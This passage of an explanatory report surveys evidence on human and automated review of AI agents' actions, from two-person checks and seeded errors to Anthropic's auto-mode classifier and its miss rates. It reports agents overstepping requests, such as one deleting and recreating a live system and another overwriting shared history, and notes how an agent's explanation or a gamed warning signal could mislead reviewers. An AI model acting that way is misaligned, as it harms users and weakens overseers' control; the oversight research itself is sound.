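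The same person looked both times, so the experiment does not directly measure what a second person adds. Someone who habitually neglects one corner of the screen will neglect it both times, but a colleague may check it. Two people might therefore have fewer misses in common than one person looking twice. The researchers found no display that almost everyone missed, but said the experiment was probably too small to detect such displays unless the effect was very large.

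All the targets were also easy to see once someone pointed them out. In an earlier experiment with fainter letters, people were more likely to miss the faintest ones both times. Some dangerous commands are even harder to spot, because a request like `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does.

Suppose 20% of dangerous requests show no sign of danger on the screen, and each reviewer misses one in eight of the rest by chance. Each reviewer then misses 30% of all dangerous requests. If two reviewers work separately, about 21% get past both, rather than the 9% expected from multiplying 30% by 30%. Even a hundred reviewers would miss the 20% that show no sign. A second reviewer can catch those only by opening the script, and a single reviewer who opened it would be just as effective.

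### When people share the work

The calculations so far assume that people try equally hard with or without a partner, but psychologists have often found that people make less effort when they share responsibility for a task. This is called social loafing, and laboratory studies have found it in people who clap or pull a rope as part of a group. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have spent years studying whether it also undermines safety checks.

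Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants ordered chemicals and changed coolant while an automated system diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. They could verify each of the system's 144 diagnoses by opening two readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that the person at the next desk was monitoring the same system and that the experimenters would evaluate only the pair's combined result.

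People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner each checked an average of 85. Pairs averaged 125 when counting every diagnosis that at least one member checked, but the difference from people working alone could have been due to chance.

Lower effort explains the disappointing result better than shared blind spots do. Two people who each independently checked 85 of the 144 diagnoses would together cover about 120, slightly fewer than the real pairs did. If each had checked as many diagnoses as the solo operators, they would have covered about 137. However, the automation never failed in this experiment, so it measured how much people checked, not whether they detected errors.

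Later experiments included failures for people to find. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring with a partner checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the pairs' results were no better than those of individuals. Loafing by itself would not normally produce a result this bad, because two people who each find 25% fewer failures should together still find more than one person does, unless that person finds nearly 90% of them or the partners tend to miss the same ones.

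Other pairs in the experiment expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. Each member checked about as much as someone working alone and found a similar share of failures, so the pair together did better than one person. Expecting individual feedback seems to have been enough to restore their effort. Approval logs often record who approved a request, but that may not have the same effect if nobody checks whether the approvals were right.

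In 2022, Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey ran two experiments on working in sequence, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second person could not see the first one's results, neither person loafed. When the second person could see that their partner had done almost everything correctly, the second person checked substantially less and did not put the saved effort into the other tasks. Pairs still caught more defects than individuals in both experiments.

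Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, repeated the comparison with a single task. About 60 people in each of two experiments searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of them. In the first experiment, second inspectors saw no marks from their partner. In the second, they saw marks the researchers had scripted, which were perfect for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become distracted. The table shows the share of targets people found. Its second row covers only the last quarter of the images.

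| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second inspector sees no marks | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Second inspector has seen a partner's marks | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

The pairs clearly outperformed individuals in both experiments. The result without marks also nearly answers the question Wolfe and colleagues left open. If the inspectors who found 50% and 46% of the targets had missed targets independently, together they would have found about 73%. They found 71%, so the assumption of independence was nearly right for this task.

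Seeing the first inspector's marks changed how second inspectors worked. They spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 9 for first inspectors, and made far fewer false marks, 0.4 on average compared with 3.8. They seem to have become reluctant to disagree with a partner who was nearly always right, but they did not find a measurably smaller share of targets than people working alone. The earlier experiment with three tasks found a large drop in effort, which suggests that seeing a partner's results does more harm to busy people, such as a developer who reviews a colleague's approved change between other jobs.

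People may also relax when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for defects. About half received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. It marked 91 of 96 correctly and missed five near the end. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

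Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards without rushing. The students who worked after the robot apparently looked at the defects without noticing them. An employer who measured only how long reviewers spent, or whether they had opened every file, would have missed the problem.

### Reviews of two-person checks outside medicine

Research from outside healthcare is much less encouraging than the mammogram experiments. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) searched for quantitative studies and found only nine. Two were about aviation, three were about chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology studies of proofreading or visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them.

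Nine studies are very few for a practice that industries have used for decades, and most were only of fair quality. The review may also overlap with the Berlin research, which simulates a chemical plant. The 2016 Berlin experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit. The later mammogram experiments found one, so a second person seems to add a lot in some cases and nothing in others, depending on how the two people work.

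In a later study by the same research group, *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People also did better on tasks that required matching information than on tasks that required analysis. Interruptions had no detectable effect.

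This supports hiding reviewers' answers from each other. But every participant worked with a partner, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of pair would have done better than one person working alone. Approving a command is also often more like analysis than matching, since the reviewer has to work out what a script will do.

### Double-checks in hospitals

The largest body of evidence from real work comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

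The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for over 93% of these, but only 36 of the checks, or 1% of the required total, were independent. Nearly all the others were "primed", meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as "Can you check that this is 5 milligrams of morphine?"

The required double-checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were an estimated 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison group was small, with only 231 doses for which nurses skipped or did not finish the check. The study included only 36 independent checks, far too few to judge that method. It is therefore good evidence of what happens when a hospital orders double-checks, but weak evidence of what independent checks could achieve.

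Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a specific doubt, and a colleague may take the request more seriously because it is unusual. But the researchers did not randomise the checks, so the difference may instead arise because nurses who volunteer for extra checks are more careful or less busy.

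Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Primed checks may take time away from care that would help patients more.

A wider search of the medical literature reached a similar conclusion. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. No study examined whether double-checks reduced harm to patients.

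The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US organisation that promotes independent checks, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but still favoured careful use of independent checks. This position is reasonable, because most studies comparing double-checks with single checks did not establish how often nurses had worked independently. The same gap means that hospitals have adopted the double-check rule without good evidence that it works.

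Double-checks are harder in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that staff could still have corrected during a two-nurse check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step during the check but did not recognise the error. With no catches in 29 cases, the true catch rate could be as high as about 10%, but not much higher.

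Nurses know about some of these weaknesses. In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28% of the nurses surveyed agreed that the double-check was often a superficial routine, and nearly half said that two colleagues sometimes make the same error. Only 7% thought there were too many checks.

Nurses omit double-checks partly because of their working conditions. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why this happens and what might help. Nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted, could not find a colleague, had too much work or thought the risk was low. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior one. A company that tells two developers to approve every command should expect the same obstacles. Software can prevent developers from skipping the second approval by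 refusing to run a command until two people have clicked, but the second person can still click without checking the command.

### The second operator in Uber's test cars

Uber once cut the job of watching an AI system from two people to one, and an accident investigation examined the consequences. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at her phone.

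Until autumn 2017, each car carried two operators, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat who used a laptop to record what the system did. Uber then gave the recording work to the driver, who used a tablet, and explained that staff could add notes from the car's logs after it returned to base. The company treated the second operator as a data collector and had found a cheaper way to collect the data.

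The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, thought the second operator had done more than that. Its 2019 report found that the simpler display had made the job easier, but that removing one operator had increased the demands on the other and taken away a safeguard against automation complacency. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did, and the Board concluded that removing the second operator had made this weak oversight worse.

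The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It could not establish that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. A second operator typing on a laptop might also have missed the few seconds in which she was visible. But the driver had looked at the phone repeatedly during the trip, so a colleague in the next seat would have had many minutes to object. Many people would not have taken out the phone at all with a colleague beside them.

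If that is right, the second operator helped mainly by watching the driver. This fits the 2018 Berlin experiment's finding that people work harder when they expect someone to look at their individual performance. The silence at Malmstrom gives some reason for doubt, because colleagues who spend every day together may tolerate each other's habits. Uber went back to two operators after the crash but also added a camera system that detected inattention, so its later record can't be used to tell which change helped.

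Like other evidence from test driving, the case applies most directly to developers who watch an agent with automatic approval switched on. A colleague in the same room may notice that the developer has left the desk, which someone reading the same log on another screen will not see.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a security camera with a database of suspects. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as passport gates.

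However, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The Act does not limit the exception to emergencies, so a national law could exempt the police in routine cases too, although the people who drafted the Act may have been thinking of urgent ones.

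Like the rest of Article 14, the rule will not apply to these systems until 2 December 2027.

The word "separately" suggests that two people glancing at the same screen together would not be enough. But the Act does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. Its introductory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and says it could be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically. So an operator could confirm a match and pass it to a colleague with the confirmation attached, much as nurses do in a primed check.

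Article 12 of the Act makes individual responsibility visible by requiring the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match. The Berlin experiments suggest that this could reduce loafing, provided somebody uses the logs to give feedback.

Research on face matching gives some support for the rule. People are poor at telling whether two photographs show the same stranger, and Andrew Dowsett and Mike Burton found in 2015 that pairs did better than individuals. However, a search of a large database tends to return people who look alike, so two reviewers who see the same convincing lookalike may well make the same mistake.

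The arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020 shows how a second confirmation can add almost nothing. Software had matched a poor image from a shop's security video to his old driving licence photo. Detroit police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. She picked out Williams. He was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case. Checking a different source, such as where he had been on the day of the theft, would have been more useful than a second look at his face.

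Requiring two confirmations also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer independently confirms 90% of true matches, both confirm only 81%. That loss may be acceptable when the alternative is a wrongful arrest, but it explains why police forces might resist the rule.

### Second sign-offs on AI-written code

No law appears to require a second person to approve code just because an AI wrote it. Companies and software platforms have their own rules, and reports about the best-known case contradict each other.

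In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called a meeting about a series of outages, some connected with AI coding tools. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that a senior executive planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false. It said only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

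Business Insider, whose report NDTV summarises, described a different rule, citing internal documents. For 90 days, two people would have to review changes to about 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems. This is consistent with Amazon's denial, because the rule covered all code, not only AI-assisted code. Covering all code is arguably the better design, because a bad change to a checkout page does the same damage whoever wrote it, and a rule only for AI-assisted code gives engineers a reason to hide that they used AI.

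The documents also attributed a large outage on 5 March to a change that someone released without going through the formal approval process. More reviewers would not have helped, because the change never reached them.

Something similar reportedly happened at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. An engineer let the company's coding agent, Kiro, work on a system, and the agent decided to delete and recreate it, according to the Financial Times' sources. The resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but that this engineer had broader permissions than usual. Amazon blamed misconfigured access, not the AI. According to GeekWire, the company has since required peer review for access to live systems.

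On either account, the two-person rule failed because the software allowed an exception. One member of a missile crew cannot gain control of both keys by asking an administrator for wider permissions. An organisation that wants a comparable guarantee would have to ensure that no single person can grant an exception.

GitHub, a platform on which developers store and review code, has a coding agent called Copilot that can write a change and ask the user to review it. In projects that require approvals, the user's own approval does not count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so somebody else has to approve as well. This rule applies much more widely than to code on GitHub.

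This treats the person who instructed the agent as the author of the code, so a developer can't use an agent to get round a rule that would apply to code they wrote themselves. It also brings in a colleague who has less reason than the developer to overlook a problem.

The rule may do less to catch mistakes. The colleague usually has other work waiting and may be able to see that the developer is satisfied with the change. Second inspectors in the Berlin experiments cut their effort most under those conditions. Nobody appears to have published the catch rate of two people who approve AI-written code or agents' commands, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In future, the second approval may not come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number.

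## Measures meant to keep approvals reliable

A second reviewer adds work to every approval and can miss the same bad requests as the first. Employers can instead try to make one reviewer more reliable, or send people fewer actions to review.

### Seeded errors in airport screening

Airports have long experience with seeded errors. Many use threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe its use at one European airport, where 2.9% of images contained a fictional threat. Screeners, the officers who inspect the images, pressed a button when they suspected a prohibited item, and the system immediately showed whether it was fictional. If it was, they inspected the image again without the fictional threat.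 Otherwise, staff searched the bag.

Airports use the scores to find weak screeners. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who catches too few fictional threats must take extra training and pass a test before returning to the job, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). Fictional threats also make threats appear more often, which should weaken the tendency to miss rare items.

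Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much this could help someone who approves AI actions. The reviewer in an earlier example had a d′ of 2.56, adjusted their threshold to minimise mistakes, and caught about 30% of dangerous requests when 1% of requests were dangerous. If the employer adds seeded errors until they make up 3% of all requests, and the reviewer cannot tell them from real dangerous requests, almost 4% of requests are ones the reviewer should refuse. The threshold that minimises mistakes then falls from 1.79 to 1.24, and the reviewer catches about 51% of dangerous requests. False refusals rise from about 1 to about 6 per 1,000 harmless requests.

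Laboratory evidence also suggests that seeding helps. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 32 students look for a T or an O in displays of 24 letters. A fifth of the 150 ordinary displays contained one. In a second version, the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a target, and they circled the target after the student answered. Students found 68.0% of the targets in the ordinary displays without seeding and 75.6% with it, and false alarms did not measurably increase. But the seeded displays made up a quarter of the task, almost nine times their share at the airport, so a realistic rate of seeding may help much less.

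The benefit was also narrow. In a larger experiment with the same letters, Becker and colleagues found that students got no better at finding a target that never appeared in the seeded displays. Eye tracking suggested that this was because seeding drew students' eyes towards letters that resembled the target they had seen most often. Likewise, a developer who often sees seeded deletions may become quick to notice deletions but no better at catching a script that uploads passwords. An employer would have to seed every kind of danger it cares about, including kinds that have not happened yet.

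Another experiment by the same researchers suggested that seeding works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Feedback on every item can do harm, because it strengthens the reluctance, described by Caruso and colleagues, to report rare targets. Employers should therefore probably tell reviewers how they did on seeded errors, but not confirm every harmless approval.

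Other laboratory results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. No controlled trial at a working checkpoint appears to have tested whether fictional threats help screeners catch real ones.

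Seeded errors also have to look real. In the 2022 study of realism, 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Similarly, a seeded command to delete a folder that isn't in the project would test whether the developer knows the project, and a developer who spotted it might still approve a plausible deletion.

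### How many seeded errors an employer needs

The margin of error for a measured catch rate depends on the number of seeded errors, n, and the true catch rate, p:

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

For a reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous requests, the formula gives these margins.

| Seeded errors | Margin of error | Likely range of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | 62% to 98% |
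| 50 | ±11 points | 69% to 91% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | ±4 points | 76% to 84% |

One hundred seeded errors are enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one, but not a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 85%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many seeded errors.

Buser and colleagues reached a similar figure from almost 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. While the average score stayed below 90%, about 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions that affect someone's job, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 threats, and ideally more than 0.9, which took 481. By the last six months, screeners scored so highly that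 a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 threats each, more than any of them had seen. They may have improved or begun to recognise the pictures, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year.

A reviewer who handles 60 requests a day, 3% of them seeded with errors, needs about 11 weeks to see 100 seeded errors, although reading all 100 takes less than half an hour at 16 seconds each. A team of ten would reach 100 in just over a week. That is soon enough to notice a collapse in the team's catch rate, but each member would have seen only about ten seeded errors, which is too few to learn much about any one person.

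Reviewers may catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on fictional threats also caught more of these items, with the odds of catching one about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in score. But screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, less than their scores on fictional threats would suggest. An employer can therefore use seeded errors to compare reviewers or track them over time, but should expect the true catch rate to be lower.

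False alarms are easier to estimate from approval logs than from baggage records. Screeners reject many bags for harmless reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate. Nearly all ordinary requests for AI actions are harmless, so the share that a reviewer refuses is a good estimate of the false refusal rate. An employer who also seeds errors would then have both numbers needed to calculate d′.

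Seeding has risks. The software must never run a seeded command. A screener who sees threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no fictional threat. Mitchell and colleagues recommend seeded errors for people supervising AI agents, but they also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to raise their scores.

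### Rules that users set in advance

A user can also decide once and let software apply the decision. Each request then requires no attention, and the user makes the choice calmly instead of in the middle of other work.

In Yan's August 2026 experiment, a group of 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. This group blocked less overreach than people who decided on every action, because most of its rules were "ask" and its members then approved when asked.

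The group faced 245 overreaching actions. The rules blocked 31 and let 15 run automatically. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133. If they had approved only 40.3% of these, as people without rules did, the group would have blocked about 61% of its overreach, close to the 59.6% blocked by people without rules. The few firm rules therefore had little effect either way, and almost all of the difference came from the approvals.

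Participants with rules may have approved more because the strictest of them had chosen "never", so that only lenient people still saw prompts, but this explains at most part of the difference. When the agent proposed announcing publicly that the user was travelling, 31 of the 35 participants with rules saw the prompt and 15 approved. Even if the other four would have refused, 43% of the group approved, compared with 21% of the people who decided on every action. However, each group had only about 35 people, and Yan notes that the experiment cannot show why people with rules approved more.

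Both of the agent's attempts to read private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything the task required. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", apparently to leave themselves the option of approving, and then approved 32 of the 46 attempts. They could not have known in advance that no legitimate request would come, and "never" rules for other kinds of action did block 11 steps that the task required.

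The rules saved less effort than expected. Participants who used them spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who decided on every action, and the difference could have been due to chance. The saving should grow over weeks of use because people write the rules only once. Participants felt equally in control whichever system they used, so an employer could not identify the weaker system by asking users how in control they felt.

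Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after several approvals, a system could propose a rule for that case alone, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used 205 people's answers about which data they would share to build a model that predicts a user's decisions. The predictions matched people's own decisions 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when the model was confident. But matching a person's decisions is only useful if those decisions were good, because a model that learned from someone who approves everything would also approve everything.

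Rules also need software that can recognise what they cover. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort tools into categories based on their descriptions. With a "never" rule in place, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

### An automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode takes most decisions away from the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. Its fast first stage leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a slower second stage works through the case and makes the final decision.

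The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to allow something it should block. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. Anthropic published these error rates:

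| Actions tested | Number | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage eliminates most false refusals but lets through more of the dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the full system blocks about five harmless actions for every dangerous one it stops. These mistaken blocks matter little when the agent can try another approach, but a person who had to deal with each one would find them tiresome.

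The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only overreach that somebody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier may do better or worse on unnoticed overreach.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent then overwrites the project's shared history. Users are better placed to catch such errors because they know what they meant, but only if they read the approval request.

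Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier against synthetic attacks in a pilot with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's August 2026 article. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

A person who checks the classifier's work may add little. If Anthropic's paid testers had been able to stop commands that the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate, perhaps because some commands are hard for both people and software to judge.

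Passing the doubtful cases to the user does not solve the problem either. A third group in Yan's experiment had an automated reviewer that sent it all seven overreaching actions and only three of the eleven required ones. Although this selection was close to ideal, participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The group therefore blocked no more than the people who decided on every action, though it saw 10 prompts instead of 18.

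### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use in May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

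These sessions involved real projects, which answers a major objection to the study with paid testers. But users chose their own mode. Developers who work on live databases might prefer to approve each action themselves, and they have more opportunity to cause serious harm. Manual approval would then look worse than auto mode even if the two were equally safe.

The comparison also depends on why the safety system flagged each session. If it often flags sessions because the classifier blocked something, the auto mode group would contain many sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage. Anthropic does not say what triggers a flag or how many sessions it compared. The difference could easily be chance if each group had 100 sessions, but almost certainly not if each had 1,000.

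One likely bias works against auto mode. Agents tend to work longer without interruption in this mode, so each session probably contains more actions that could go wrong. A per-action comparison might therefore favour auto mode even more.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. An outside group could settle much of the question by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other and counting the harm in all their sessions, including those that weren't flagged.

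### Prompts that slow or redirect judgement

Better prompts might help reviewers decide well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers a question at important moments, such as what assumption their approval depends on, or having them record their own view before they see the AI's. However, the physicians in the heart-sound trial did no better when they had to judge first. Extra time is also of little use to someone who does not know where to look, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forcing people to answer more slowly among the remedies that failed.

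*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a nudge, a cue meant to influence a decision without restricting it. The nudge was meant to direct physicians' attention to the doubtful cases. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to work with or without it. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

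The nudge had two parts. Physicians first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so they would know roughly how far to trust it. Each recommendation then came with an accuracy score and a traffic-light signal, which the researchers obtained by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. In an earlier trial by the same research group, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points on average. The nudge may therefore have prevented much of this kind of loss, although the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

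The improvement may have come more from the three models than from the physicians. A red light meant that the three models had flagged the answer as doubtful, which gave the physician new information as well as a reason to look harder. The trial combined the light with the accuracy cue, so it cannot separate their effects. To find out whether the light made physicians think, researchers could give another group a light that sometimes turned green for a wrong answer. If those physicians accepted more errors than physicians with no light, they would merely have shifted their trust from the AI that gave the answer to the light.

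That risk matters for commands. If a warning light turned red for 80% of dangerous commands, and developers refused 70% of those but only 10% of the dangerous ones marked green, they would catch 58% overall, far more than the paid testers did. But they would approve 90% of the dangerous commands the light missed, and an attacker who could keep the light green would get almost any command approved. The light also requires several extra model runs per request, which is trivial for a diagnosis but could add up for an agent that makes hundreds of requests a day.

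### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues (August 2026) also propose that employers enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and use shifts to divide long-running work among several people. To preserve their skills, reviewers would regularly do the underlying job without AI. Missing a seeded error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. The proposals draw on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trials of their own, so their paper does not show that any of these measures helps people who approve AI actions catch a larger share of errors.

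Airport screening provides mixed evidence on the value of breaks. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, professional screeners inspected simulated X-ray images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, and breaks reduced distress but did not affect performance. Like reviewers, screeners must give an answer on every item, which may help keep them alert. The experiment lasted only an hour, while reviewers often work for eight. Less distress might also prevent exhaustion over months, which the experiment was too short to show.

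When reviewers rotate, a colleague who takes over halfway through a task has to learn what the task is before judging whether a command fits it. Rotation should therefore suit benefit officials, who receive each claim as a separate file, better than developers who supervise their own agents. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that the reviewer should not be someone who gains from the approval. This has the same drawback, because the developer who wants the work finished has a conflict of interest but also the best idea of what the agent was supposed to do.

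Practising without AI could plausibly help reviewers keep their skills, but the colonoscopy studies described earlier measured whether doctors lost skill, not whether practice restored it. Practising for half a day a week would take a tenth of a reviewer's working hours. An employer could test whether this is worthwhile by randomly assigning some reviewers to practise and comparing how many seeded errors each group catches after six months.

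### The dispute over replacing human approval

Anthropic's case for automated review is that many people already approve actions without checking or turn the prompts off, while a classifier does not tire. Turan's model of limited attention supports part of this argument because it favours sparing reviewers routine requests.

Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its engineers earlier wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases, and that someone who carefully approves every action might lose protection by switching to it.

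This advice can be consistent with the evidence that people miss most dangerous commands, because a person who sees three important requests a week is in a different position from one who sees a hundred trivial requests a day. The important requests are worth reading, a larger share of them are dangerous, and the person has time to open the script. Users often reject the agent's plans, so they can be critical, but nobody has yet shown that this carries over to rare, high-stakes commands. In Yan's experiment, the people with rules approved more overreach even though they saw fewer prompts.

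Mitchell and colleagues would keep human oversight central and redesign the work around the limits of people's attention. They accept automating checks that require no judgement, limiting what an agent may do without approval, and reviewing related actions in batches. They disagree with those who expect better-behaved AI to make human oversight unnecessary. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, so careless approvals could teach a system to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. An automated reviewer would not solve this problem if people's approvals still counted as evidence that the agent had done well.

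When reviewers perform badly, supporters of automation would take the decision away from them, while Mitchell and colleagues would first ask whether the reviewers had enough time, information and rest. Automation is cheaper, and the case for it is strong for a reversible edit to a draft. The case is weaker for decisions such as whether to grant a benefit claim, where the claimant may know something that no system has recorded and may need a person who can listen and has the authority to change the outcome.

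Doctors argue in *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) that requiring clinicians to approve AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They imagine a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when the AI flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and risking liability if the AI is right. Better prompts and regular breaks would not change those incentives.

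In a 2022 paper, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision, and then blame that official when something goes wrong.

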